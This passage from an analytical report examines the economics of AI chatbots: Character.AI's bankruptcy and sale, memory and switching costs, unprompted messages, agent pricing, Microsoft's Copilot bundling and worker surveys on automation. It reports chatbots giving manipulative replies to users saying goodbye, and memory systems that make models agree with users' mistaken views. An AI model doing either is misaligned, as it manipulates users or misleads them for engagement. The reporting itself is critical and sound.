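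On 12 October 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American business keep running under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The next day, its chief executive, Colin Adams, filed a sworn declaration about the company's finances.

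*Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the declaration counted about 12 million monthly users and said active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on the app. Rijo notes that the declaration does not specify whether either figure dates from before or after the limits on minors. It is also unclear whether the average covers everyone who used the app that month or only those who used it on a given day. Even with these uncertainties, few consumer products come close to an average of two hours a day.

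Character.AI's income grew quickly from a very low base. Subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million in January 2024 and $2.8 million in August 2026. If every subscriber paid the full $9.99 a month, the company had about 280,000 subscribers in August 2026, or roughly one user in 40. It introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. By August 2026, advertising brought in a further $2.5 million a month.

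Computing cost more than all of this. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the figures Koebler took from the declaration. The table compares them with revenue, though the periods don't match exactly.

| Year | Computing cost per month | Revenue per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $0.6 million from subscriptions (January) |
| 2025 | $10 million | About $2.5 million (summer) |
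| 2026 | $7 million (average, January to August) | $5.3 million (August) |

Character.AI reduced its computing bill by renting cheaper chips and adapting openly available models instead of developing its own. Some of its 2024 spending therefore probably went to developing models rather than running conversations. The company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026.

Adams was asking a court to approve a quick sale, so he had a reason to describe the business as unable to survive alone. He is also a senior managing director at the firm the company had proposed as its financial adviser. But he made the declaration under oath, and creditors can check figures like those for revenue and computing.

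### The sale

Disney, which had sent Character.AI a legal demand the year before to stop using its characters, made the first offer. It bid $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property, as a "stalking horse" bid that sets the minimum for an auction. Disney did not want the app. *Character.AI破产启示录* (Yang, 2026), an article on the Chinese site DoNews, reports that Disney had already hired Character.AI's previous chief executive and about 65 technical staff, and that none of 28 potential buyers would take the whole company. Without a buyer, Character.AI would have shut down the platform and all its characters at once.

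In November, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC emerged as a buyer for the app. Character.AI tried to keep the buyer's backer secret, but the judge required it to disclose that the backer was the investment firm Octave Advisors, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Smirks and Pangs opened with a bid of $10 million and won the auction in December with $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Other consideration brought the bid's total value to more than $32 million. Disney won its licence for the original $20 million.

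The sale of the app includes its users' accounts and chat histories. State attorneys general count more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, and 42 attorneys general have objected to the sale on privacy grounds. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company replies that the buyer will keep running the platform and is not a data buyer, and that no minors' accounts will transfer. About 19 million American accounts would then remain in the sale. The judge will consider both sales at a hearing on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company hopes to complete them at the end of the month.

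### Whether engagement pays

Character.AI had highly engaged users but lost money on them. In August 2026, it earned about 44 cents for each of its 12 million monthly users, while computing cost about 58 cents per user in an average month that year. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) notes that computing costs rise with every conversation, whereas a social network can show a user one more video for almost nothing.

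Longer conversations probably made the company's finances worse. Subscription income did not rise with use. Advertising income did, but it covered only about 36 cents of every dollar spent on computing. That figure is an average over all users, and some of the computing served subscribers, who may have seen fewer ads. Still, it suggests that an extra hour with a free user lost money unless it helped persuade that person to pay. In the illustrative model's terms, computing cost more per unit of use than side income brought in, so the company should have wanted less use than its users did.

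Even with free computing, Character.AI would have lost at least $1 million a month. Its monthly loss and revenue imply total costs of $13 million to $14 million, including about $7 million for computing and about $2.5 million for staff. If it had paid only for computing and staff, it would still have lost about $4 million a month. This fits the company's position, reported by Koebler, that legal costs contributed to its failure but the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The lawsuits and regulators also scared off investors, according to Rijo, so the legal trouble did more damage than the legal bills alone.

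The figures also make it harder to explain manipulative farewells as a way to raise revenue. When De Freitas and colleagues audited Character.AI, it showed no ads, so a free user who stayed longer brought in no money and added to the company's computing costs. Yet over a quarter of its replies to a goodbye were manipulative. Either these replies did not result from a careful calculation of profit, or time on the app had value to the company that did not show up in monthly revenue.

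Investors may have given Character.AI a reason to prolong conversations. In 2025, a $1 billion valuation would have been 33 times the company's annual revenue, which made sense only if its users would one day bring in far more. A start-up in that position can use its engagement to raise money long before its customers cover its costs. For a while, investment works like the side income in the model, and it can push a company towards features that keep people talking even if each conversation loses money. When the investment stops, the company has to earn the money from its users. Character.AI's advertising revenue grew fivefold in 13 months, while its monthly users seem to have fallen. Koebler describes the changes to the product as "enshittification", slang for making a service worse to get more money out of it.

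One bankruptcy doesn't show whether engagement is profitable for other companies. Bot Mutiny reports Koebler's argument that many AI companies have similar costs, but that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to raise new money, while Meta and Google can cover losses with advertising from their other products. Such companies can run chatbots at a loss for years if they believe the attention will be valuable later. When a smaller rival fails, they may also gain some of its users.

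The price of the app suggests that its users still have some value, although far less than investors once hoped. The winning bid equals about six months of revenue at the August rate. Smirks and Pangs gets a business that has already cut its costs. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI wants the sale to be free of earlier claims as far as the law allows. The new owner may also be able to run the app more cheaply. At the August level of advertising, computing costs would have to fall by about two thirds before an extra hour with the average free user brought in as much as it cost. Those costs fell by half between 2024 and 2026, partly because Character.AI stopped building its own models. If they keep falling, the new owner will have a financial reason, which Character.AI mostly lacked, to delay users who are trying to leave.

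## Memory, unprompted messages and the cost of leaving

A character that pleads with a user to stay delays their departure by a minute or two. A product that has stored a year of someone's projects, preferences and family news can keep them for much longer, because leaving means starting again. The stored context also makes the product more useful, so it is especially hard to separate its benefit to the user from its benefit to the company.

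### How a chatbot remembers

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The product around it saves text about the user and adds that text to later prompts. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into three steps. Extraction turns a conversation into short notes, such as "The user is vegetarian". Retrieval finds the notes relevant to a new question. The last step inserts them into the prompt, and the model answers as if the user had just mentioned them.

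Many assistants skip retrieval and insert everything. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the resulting prompt as

*p* = [*M* ‖ *q*]

where *M* is all the stored notes, *q* is the new question, and ‖ means that one text follows the other. With this design, a note about a divorce is in the prompt even when the user wants help with a spreadsheet.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that in 2024 ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories, which it wrote during conversations, mostly after a strong cue such as "remember". These memories went out of date, so ChatGPT might keep recommending restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reads across many past chats and keeps a summary up to date. In 2026 it made an improved version the basis of the whole memory system. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT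 can also draw on the user's files and on connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how memory helps users. An underwater photographer asks what to buy to control a flash, and ChatGPT with memory names a part that suits the camera and housing they already own, whereas without memory it gives a long checklist and leaves them to work out what fits. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, recall of facts about the user improved from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 in OpenAI's own tests.

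Memory benefits OpenAI by giving customers a reason to stay. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user has left that setting on. But OpenAI says it could offer dreaming to free users only after cutting the computing it needs about fivefold. As in the illustrative model, a fall in cost led the company to supply more persistence, and here users probably wanted it.

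Gemini's memory is on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Anthropic designed Claude's memory to focus on work, so it may not keep personal details unrelated to the user's job. That is closer to a minimal-agency design, at least for someone who uses Claude only at work.

### Scheduled work and messages that the product starts

Once a product has stored context, it can act on that context while the user is away. A scheduler runs the model at a set time with a saved instruction and the user's notes, and the product sends the result as a notification.

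In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Pulse, which did research overnight and delivered five to ten cards each morning on subjects it picked from the user's past chats. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) said a card was also "possibly an excuse to begin a conversation with the chatbot". OpenAI presented the limited number of cards as a safeguard. In The Verge's *OpenAI really, really wants you to start your day with ChatGPT Pulse*, a technical lead at the company said that "this experience ends" and that its purpose is not to keep people scrolling. The limit addresses how long people stay, but a morning briefing mainly affects how often they visit, and OpenAI tracks daily return visits.

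OpenAI has since retired Pulse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* explains that proactive features are most useful when they are personal, lead to action and let the user steer, and it cites "strong engagement" with scheduled tasks, which replaced Pulse. People who liked the briefing can ask ChatGPT to schedule one. The result may look the same, but it is much less likely to exceed what the user needs because the user asked for it.

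Sood (2026), in *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day*, describes the upgraded ChatGPT tasks that arrived in June 2026. They can repeat a prompt, send a reminder, or watch a topic and alert the user to meaningful news. The cheaper Go plan allowed three active tasks and the Pro plan 15, so the upgrade also gave OpenAI something to sell. In August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), free users got three tasks, each running at most once a day, and Plus and Pro users could have ChatGPT respond to events such as a new email. An event-triggered task sends nothing when nothing happens, whereas a daily briefing arrives even when there is nothing worth reading. For many purposes the event-triggered task is the better design, even though it gives people fewer reasons to open the app.

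Meta's chatbots went further by sending messages that users had not asked for. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) told users that its assistant, Meta AI, "can't message you or your group first". Two years later, Business Insider obtained documents about Project Omni, in which Meta and a data-labelling company, Alignerr, were training the characters that people create in Meta's AI Studio to send follow-up messages. The project aimed to bring users back and raise retention, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025). Meta had not broken its 2023 assurance, which covered a different product, but its attitude to unprompted messages had changed.

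*Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*, a TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana, reports that Meta confirmed it was testing a feature that lets AI characters message users unprompted. A character could write only within 14 days after the user began a conversation, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages. In a sample message, a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" offers recommendations for the user's next movie night.

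These limits spare people who tried a character once and lost interest. They also select the users most likely to reply, so they suit a retention project as well as a polite one. Five messages about films do not show that someone wants to hear from the character next week. A student who has been practising Spanish with a character might be glad of a reminder, and the character could find out by asking at the end of the chat whether to write again. If Meta's follow-ups mainly serve users, asking first would lose it few of the replies that matter. (New York's definition of a companion chatbot includes both memory across sessions and unprompted questions about emotions, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, notes.)

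### What a year of stored context is worth

Memory can keep people with a product even when a rival is better. As an invented example, suppose a freelance translator's assistant saves her 600 minutes a month before counting memory, and a rival at the same price would save her 630. With either product, each month of use adds stored context that saves her another 10 minutes in every later month, because she has less to explain. This benefit levels off at 120 minutes a month after a year.

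After three months, her assistant saves her 630 minutes a month, and the rival would save her as much from its first day. She can switch without losing anything, and once both memories are full, the rival will save her 30 minutes a month more than her current assistant would.

After a year, her assistant saves her 720 minutes a month. If she switches now, the rival saves her 630 minutes in the first month and 640 in the second, and doesn't reach 720 until the tenth. By then she has lost 450 minutes compared with staying. From the thirteenth month the rival saves her 750 minutes a month, 30 more than her old assistant, but she doesn't make up the loss until the end of the 26th month. If she expects the market to change before then, it is sensible for her to stay with the worse product.

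| When she switches | Context that moves with her | Minutes saved in the first month with the rival | Months until the switch pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a year | None | 630 | 26 |
| After a year | Half | 690 | 7 |
| After a year | All | 750 | At once |

Moving half of the context shortens the wait by far more than half. Her first month with the rival then falls 30 minutes short instead of 90, and she catches up in the fourth month instead of the tenth. By then she has 60 lost minutes to make up instead of 450.

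The company can therefore let its product fall a little behind, or add features she doesn't want, without losing her. In the illustrative model, user value then accounts for a smaller share of the firm's income. The memory itself saves her two hours a month, and the product would serve her worse without it, so it isn't excess agency. The switching cost arises because the notes stay behind when she leaves.

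The example probably overstates the cost of leaving for people who use a chatbot for unrelated questions, or whose notes soon go out of date. It may understate it for companion apps. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that confiding in a product makes it psychologically as well as practically harder to leave, and that stored history will help leading firms keep their market share. This proposition is theoretical and still needs measurement. Google considers the barrier high enough to advertise against, and tells prospective customers in *Make the switch* (Sanglaji) that starting over with an unfamiliar assistant "can feel daunting".

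### What people know about their stored context

Users can weigh the benefits of memory only if they know what the product has kept. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 regular ChatGPT users who donated their data. Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and also found that ChatGPT had created more than 95% of entries without a request.

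Both studies looked for words such as "remember" and "store", so they could have missed requests such as "from now on, use British spelling". The true share of unrequested memories is probably somewhat lower than reported, though it would have to be much lower to change the overall finding. OpenAI had also told users that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked.

The content of the memories is more troubling. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not proactively remember sensitive information, yet Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of participants. About half of all entries recorded something psychological, such as a goal or a fear. Still, 84% of entries were grounded directly in what the user had said. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT sometimes recorded a passing symptom as a lasting diagnosis. They cite earlier research in which most users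 assumed that what they disclosed would stay within one chat.

These studies covered the older list of saved memories, which a user could read line by line. The newer summary is harder to check because OpenAI says it doesn't show everything ChatGPT remembers. To remove a fact, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any other source that contains it. The option "Don't mention this again" doesn't delete the original. The number of people who turn memory off would be informative only if it were counted among those who know memory is on.

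### Evidence that people want continuity

Some users want chatbots with more memory than they have now. In the study by Dash and colleagues, 25 of the 80 participants had asked ChatGPT to remember something at least once. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) describes a field study of a stress-management chatbot that, for one group, remembered measurements from a wearable device. About 41% of that group praised the chatbot's memory, its use of their data or a related kind of personalization, against 14% of the control group. One participant liked not having to explain so much about how they felt. Both groups wanted the chatbot to remember more of their conversations.

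The strongest complaints on OpenAI's own forum concern losing memory. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread started by the user Deltarune, several people object that the automatic summary blurs instructions they had saved on purpose. One had stored rules for editing drafts and handling uncertainty, and called the old list the "killer feature" that kept them with ChatGPT instead of Claude. They stayed mainly because they could inspect and correct what ChatGPT remembered. They also asked for a way to import and export their memories, which suggests they were not simply locked in.

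Whether memory makes people use a chatbot more is less clear. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, remembering earlier chats made no difference to how people rated the model. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games and found the chatbot no more habit-forming. After the study, 14 people said they had kept using the chatbot, and 40 said they had kept playing the games. That experiment did not isolate memory, and its participants had not chosen a companion for themselves. A company could test the effect of memory by giving it to a random half of its new users and following both groups for a year. It would need to record how well each group's tasks went as well as who stayed, because memory could raise retention by helping people or by making it harder to leave.

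### When memory makes a model agree

Stored context can also make answers worse. Bensal and colleagues generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked a model with access to that history a related question. They counted how often the model gave the wrong answer the user favoured after answering correctly without any history. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the full transcript and with three commercial memory systems.

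| How the model received the history | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The increase is small on factual questions and very large on moral ones, although the moral questions were cases where most people agree about the right answer. Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the increase to extraction, because the notes taken from a transcript often keep the user's mistaken view and omit the assistant's correction. When simulated users admitted their mistake, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

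The same mechanism helps when the user is right. When memory contained the user's correct view on a moral question that a model had first answered wrongly, the model gave the right answer 72% to 87% of the time. Memory seems to make models follow the user more, whether the user is right or wrong. Including the assistant's replies in the notes, or summarising the whole history, reduced the sycophancy without worsening factual recall, so a company can fix much of the sycophancy without giving up memory.

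Pulipaka and colleagues report a far higher figure, a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on their sycophancy tests. They searched for combinations of memories and questions that would make models fail, so this is not an estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use. More usefully, they found that models which misused memory less were not consistently worse at using it well.

A company can end up with a flattering product without wanting one. People tend to like agreement, so a company that judges a memory feature by engagement could easily mistake the flattery for a benefit.

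### Taking memory to a rival

Letting people take their stored context with them makes it easier to switch chatbots, but the usual method is crude. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives users a prompt to paste into their old chatbot, asking it to list everything it has stored about them. They copy the answer into Claude, which turns it into separate notes. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. Users leaving Claude can ask it to write out its memories word for word.

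Gemini also accepts a pasted list, and it can import a file of up to 5 GB of past chats from ChatGPT or Claude. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* lists the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as excluded, although Google's British announcement presents the tools as available there. Google uses imported chats to improve its services and train its models, so it gains data as well as a customer.

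ChatGPT lets people download their chats but had no built-in way to import memory from Claude as of July 2026, according to MemoryPlugin's *Switch from Claude to ChatGPT without starting from scratch*. MemoryPlugin sells a product that does this, but Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* also found no bulk import and advised readers to retype lost memories one at a time. A market leader has less commercial reason to offer such imports than a challenger does, because it has fewer customers to win from each rival.

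A pasted list is only a partial transfer. The old chatbot writes the list, and the user can't easily tell whether it is complete. The list also can't recreate a scheduled task or a connection to an email account. A full chat history contains much more, but the new chatbot has to extract its own notes from it and may pick out different details than the old one did.

Article 20 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to receive personal data they have provided and pass it to another company. IIPRD's *Data Portability and AI* points out that the right covers only automated processing based on consent or a contract, and that a direct transfer between companies must be technically feasible. A user's own messages fit Article 20's wording well, but a note that the user fears failure probably falls outside it because the product inferred it. Data Transfer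 Initiative's *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024), from an organisation that promotes such transfers, argues that portability should cover what users type and the replies they receive, but not inferred data. That would leave out part of what makes a memory valuable, though a rival could infer much of it again from the chats.

A separate right, under Article 15, lets people obtain a copy of their personal data. Participants in the study by Dash and colleagues used it and received files that included their saved memories. So people can get at least some of these notes, even if no company has to accept them.

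Direct transfer between services is still mostly unfinished, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026). The organisation has written a common format for exported conversations, so that each company would not have to interpret its rivals' files. A Bennett School article (2025) describes chat downloads as common practice now, but reports a concern that companies will restrict them as personal data become more valuable.

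The drawback of easier transfer is that it gives a second company everything the first one knew about the user. About one in five of the conversations that Zaman and Hoque studied contained personal health information. Anthropic suggests that people edit the export prompt to leave out sensitive details before importing anything. Someone who wants help with translation could transfer only a page of glossary notes.

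## How autonomy is sold at work, and how much of it people want

People who dislike their own chatbot can stop using it, even if they have to retype some notes. At work, the employer usually chooses the software, and the staff who will supervise it may never see the price or the alternatives. The buyer may know little about the task, so the product's label, pricing and default settings can influence the buyer more than they would an experienced user.

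### The agent label

In 2025, many software companies called their products agents without changing what the products did. The research company Gartner called this "agent washing", according to ITPro. It found vendors using the name for existing chatbots, AI assistants and robotic process automation (software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes). Thousands of vendors claimed to sell agentic products, but Gartner counted only about 130 real ones.

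The count depends on Gartner's criteria, and Gartner sells advice to software buyers, who need more of it when they can't trust labels. But the word "agent" is certainly easy to apply loosely. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, compare definitions of an agent from computer science, law and industry, and call the sense now common in industry "watered down". They point out that many so-called multi-agent systems are programs split into parts that each call a language model, much as programmers have long split programs into subroutines. A buyer who sees the label on such a system learns how it was built, but still needs to know what it will do without asking and which mistakes staff will have to catch.

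A chatbot relabelled as an agent has less autonomy than its seller promised, which is the opposite of excess agency, but the relabelling suggests that sellers expect buyers to pay for autonomy before asking what it is for. People in the feature-fatigue experiments similarly chose features that they later found tiresome. Verma, a Gartner analyst, argued that many uses sold as agentic "don't require agentic implementations". For example, an employer might insist on an agent to copy order numbers from one system to another, which a fixed script could do. A seller who renamed a script would mislead the employer but deliver something suitable, while a seller who honestly supplied a real agent would deliver excess agency.

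Verma also thought the models of the time were too immature to pursue complex business goals on their own. Better models have since weakened that objection, but not the point that some tasks don't need an agent.

### When longer runs earn more

Business customers often pay for AI by the action or by the token, a fragment of text that companies use to measure computing. Agents use more tokens than chats, though how many more depends on the task. In a 2025 account of how it built Claude's research feature, Anthropic reported that a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team of agents about fifteen times as many.

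To see how these multiples can affect a seller's income, suppose a customer makes 300 requests a month and a chat answer costs the seller 2 cents to compute. The seller can charge either a usage-based price of 3 cents for that amount of computing or a flat fee of $20 a month.

| Design | Seller's computing cost | Monthly profit with usage-based pricing | Monthly profit with a flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|
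| Chat | $6 | $3 | $14 |
| One agent | $24 | $12 | −$4 |
| Team of agents | $90 | $45 | −$70 |

With usage-based pricing, the seller earns four times as much from an agent as from a chat, even if the result is no better. With a flat fee, the agent turns the seller's profit into a loss, which is consistent with the limits OpenAI has put on dots and scheduled tasks.

The extra computing can also improve the work. In Anthropic's own tests of research tasks, a team of agents scored about 90% higher than a single agent. Anthropic earns money from tokens, but it still advised customers to use such teams only for tasks valuable enough to justify the cost, presumably because customers who waste money on agents don't stay.

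Many companies that sell agents buy the computing from someone else. Benthall and Clark observe that a developer who builds an agent on another company's model has a reason to rely less on large models, because their cost adds to the price of the product. When an agent runs for a long time, the model's owner gains but the developer may lose money. A developer who charges per action earns more when the agent takes more actions, but wants each action to use as little computing as possible.

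Usage-based pricing can also reward unreliability. In an example from Benthall and Clark, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a four-step job correctly only 66% of the time. If the customer pays for every attempt and reruns the job until it succeeds, each finished job takes 1.52 attempts on average. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99% would reduce that to 1.04 attempts and cut the seller's revenue per finished job by almost a third. The seller could still earn more overall if customers trusted the better agent with more work. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never notices its own mistakes, though good agents often do.

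These incentives don't prove that any seller has deliberately lengthened its agents' runs. Runs also get longer when customers assign harder work, and a business that sees its bill rise without better results can negotiate a cap or leave. The danger is greatest when the person who reads the bill can't tell which runs were useful.

### Copilot and the cheaper plan

A seller can also add AI to a product people already buy, as Microsoft did with Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. On 31 October 2024 it added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Personal and Family plans in Australia and announced higher prices. The Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 a year, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. These are home subscriptions, but they show especially clearly how including a feature by default can make it hard to tell how much people want it.

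Subscribers could keep the old product at the old price by switching to a "Classic" plan without Copilot. The ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that the company misled about 2.7 million customers and deliberately hid the Classic plans to keep more people on the expensive ones. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, two emails and a blog post announcing the change did not mention the Classic plans, and subscribers learned of them only if they selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page.

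Microsoft (2025) apologised ten days later and conceded that it "could have been clearer". It offered to refund the price difference to eligible subscribers who switched to Classic by the end of the year. It also said it had added the AI features in response to demand.

Microsoft nevertheless contests the lawsuit, and the law firm Maddocks describes its defence in *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026). Microsoft admits that the emails and blog post left out the Classic plans, but argues that steady innovation is the essence of a software subscription. It says Classic was a temporary offer to keep subscribers who were about to leave, and points out that the emails explained how to manage or cancel a plan. It also cites a support article and another blog post from January 2025 that did mention Classic. Maddocks thinks the defence will struggle, because a message that seems to list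 someone's choices can mislead by omitting a cheaper one. The court had not ruled by July 2026.

Other regulators have raised similar concerns. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation in June, partly because Microsoft appeared to have moved customers to a more expensive plan by default. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) followed in July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* that British subscribers pay £84.99 a year for the Personal plan with Copilot and £59.99 for Classic, which Microsoft stopped offering to new customers. The CMA has made no finding and plans to give an update by the end of the year (*Microsoft*, 2026).

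In this case, Microsoft had a simpler plan without Copilot, with its own price. Outsiders usually have no such product to use as a comparison. If Microsoft had presented both plans side by side, customers' choices would have been good evidence of whether they thought Copilot was worth A$40 or A$50 a year. Because it didn't, someone who renewed might have wanted Copilot, might not have cared, or might have believed that the only alternative was to lose Word.

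Microsoft had a financial reason to avoid that comparison. If all 2.7 million customers paid the increase, it would bring in A$108 million to A$135 million a year. The actual gain must be smaller, since some people cancelled or found the Classic plan. But many of those who stayed may have valued Copilot, and Microsoft points out that, apart from exchange rate adjustments, it had not raised these prices since launching the plans more than ten years earlier.

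Bundling creates a different incentive from usage-based pricing because Microsoft collects the higher fee whether or not people use Copilot. Subscribers who never open it are the most profitable because they add no computing costs. Bundling therefore gives a company a reason to include an AI feature and turn it on, but not to have it run for long. In the home plans, Copilot was also more of an assistant than an autonomous agent, so the case is better evidence of how companies sell AI than of how much autonomy they build into it.

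People who choose the simpler plan, Classic, give up more than the AI. Microsoft warned that Classic might not receive new features, and in its defence it describes the plan as a static product that it will eventually discontinue. A subscriber who wants a better spreadsheet therefore has to take the assistant too. The number of people who accepted the refund would give some idea of demand for Classic, though it would miss those who ignored the email and include some who switched mainly for the money.

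### What workers want to hand over

The most detailed evidence on how much autonomy people want AI to have at work comes from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025). In early 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer tasks to build a database called WORKBank. Workers rated only tasks they knew. Before rating them, they described their work in a short recorded interview and considered whether they enjoyed each task and feared losing their job.

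Shao and colleagues asked workers how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do it completely, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), where 3 meant "moderately". For 46.1% of tasks the average was above 3, which they count as a positive attitude. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged at least 4, and 6.2% averaged 2 or less. Among workers who gave a task at least a 3, 69% said that automating it would free their time for more valuable work.

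These results support the view that companies build agents because people want them, but they also suggest that people don't want them for some kinds of work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks received a positive average rating. One worker in that sector welcomed help with repetitive steps but added, "No content creation."

Another question was about how much people should remain involved. Its scale runs in the opposite direction to the levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues defined. At H1 the AI handles the task alone, at H3 the person and the AI are equal partners, and at H5 the AI can't work without continuous human involvement. H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%). Editors were the only group that mostly chose H5.

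Shao and colleagues describe these answers as the levels workers desire, but they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". Someone could want to hand over a tedious report and still choose H3 because they expected the AI to get it wrong. The answers therefore mix what people wanted with what they thought AI could do in early 2025. The question about automation avoids most of this problem because the researchers told people to assume that the AI could do the task.

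For Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, researchers also asked 52 AI experts how much human involvement each task required with the technology of the time. Workers wanted more involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, and the gap was two levels on 16.4% of tasks. The two groups agreed on 26.9% of tasks, and workers wanted less involvement than the experts did on the remaining quarter or so. On those tasks, a product with as much autonomy as workers wanted might have made mistakes they did not expect.

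### When the worker is not the buyer

An employer may pay to automate a task even if workers want to keep it. Workers in the survey were less keen to hand over tasks that they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) or whose automation they thought might put them out of work (−0.22). Both are good reasons for a worker to refuse, but neither makes the automated version worse for the employer. A travel agent may love planning honeymoons, for example, but the agency's owner may still want to automate the work to save time.

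The test of excess agency therefore needs to specify whose purpose counts. If the owner of a travel agency wants more bookings at lower cost, an autonomous booking system may suit that purpose exactly while having far more autonomy than the agency's travel agents want it to have. Workers may also know things that the employer doesn't, such as which customers cancel if nobody calls them. Of the 28% of workers who expressed worries about AI in their interviews, 45% didn't trust it to be accurate or reliable and 23% feared that it would replace them. The buyer also wants AI to be accurate and reliable, and better models can reduce that worry, but they may well increase the fear of being replaced.

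Employers can also want an AI agent to have less autonomy than their staff would like. A salesperson might like an agent that promises customers a discount without asking, but the employer has to honour every promise. Surveys of workers alone can't reveal this disagreement, so a seller would need to ask both groups about the same task.

How much workers use AI is not a reliable measure of how much automation they want. Shao and colleagues compared their results with conversations on Claude's chat service from December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. The researchers conclude that use may reflect early adopters more than the needs of the workforce. But these ten occupations, out of 104, might employ few people, and without employment figures it is hard to judge whether 1.26% is surprisingly low.

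### Where start-ups invest

Shao and colleagues combined workers' wishes with the experts' ratings of what AI could do, which gave four groups of tasks.

| | AI could do it in early 2025 | AI could not yet do it well |
|---|---|---|
| Workers wanted automation | "Green Light" | "R&D Opportunity" |
| Workers did not want automation | "Red Light" | "Low Priority" |

They then used a language model to match companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, to the tasks each company's product might affect. One company could match several tasks. Of these matches, 41.0% fell in the "Red Light" and "Low Priority" zones, where workers had little desire for automation.

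Shao and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between investment and workers' wishes, but it is weaker evidence of pressure from sellers than it sounds. The matches between companies and tasks were spread fairly evenly across the zones, and the average number of companies per task did not differ significantly between them. Workers' average rating was not positive for 53.9% of tasks. If the zones use the same cut-off, a start-up choosing tasks at random would have picked an unwanted one more than half the time. The start-ups seem to have paid little attention to what workers wanted, rather than seeking out work that people wanted to keep.

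Most of the matched tasks were in software development and business analysis. Start-ups may have chosen these fields because programmers buy new tools and can check the results, or because founders know them best. Any of these reasons could explain why start-ups neglected other tasks that workers wanted to hand over.

Capability ratings from early 2025 are now badly out of date. As models improve and products become possible for more tasks, those tasks move from the right-hand column of the table to the left. Tasks that workers want automated move from "R&D Opportunity" to "Green Light", while tasks they would rather keep move from "Low Priority" to "Red Light". Progress can therefore increase both useful automation and resistance to automation.

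The 41.0% does not depend on the experts' ratings, because it combines both zones where workers' desire was low. It would change if start-ups chose different tasks or workers changed their minds. Workers' views may well have changed after nearly two more years of using AI, particularly if they objected mainly to its mistakes. The Stanford group has since used the survey to build JobBench, a benchmark based on work that professionals want to delegate, so developers can measure progress on those tasks.

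### What experienced users allow

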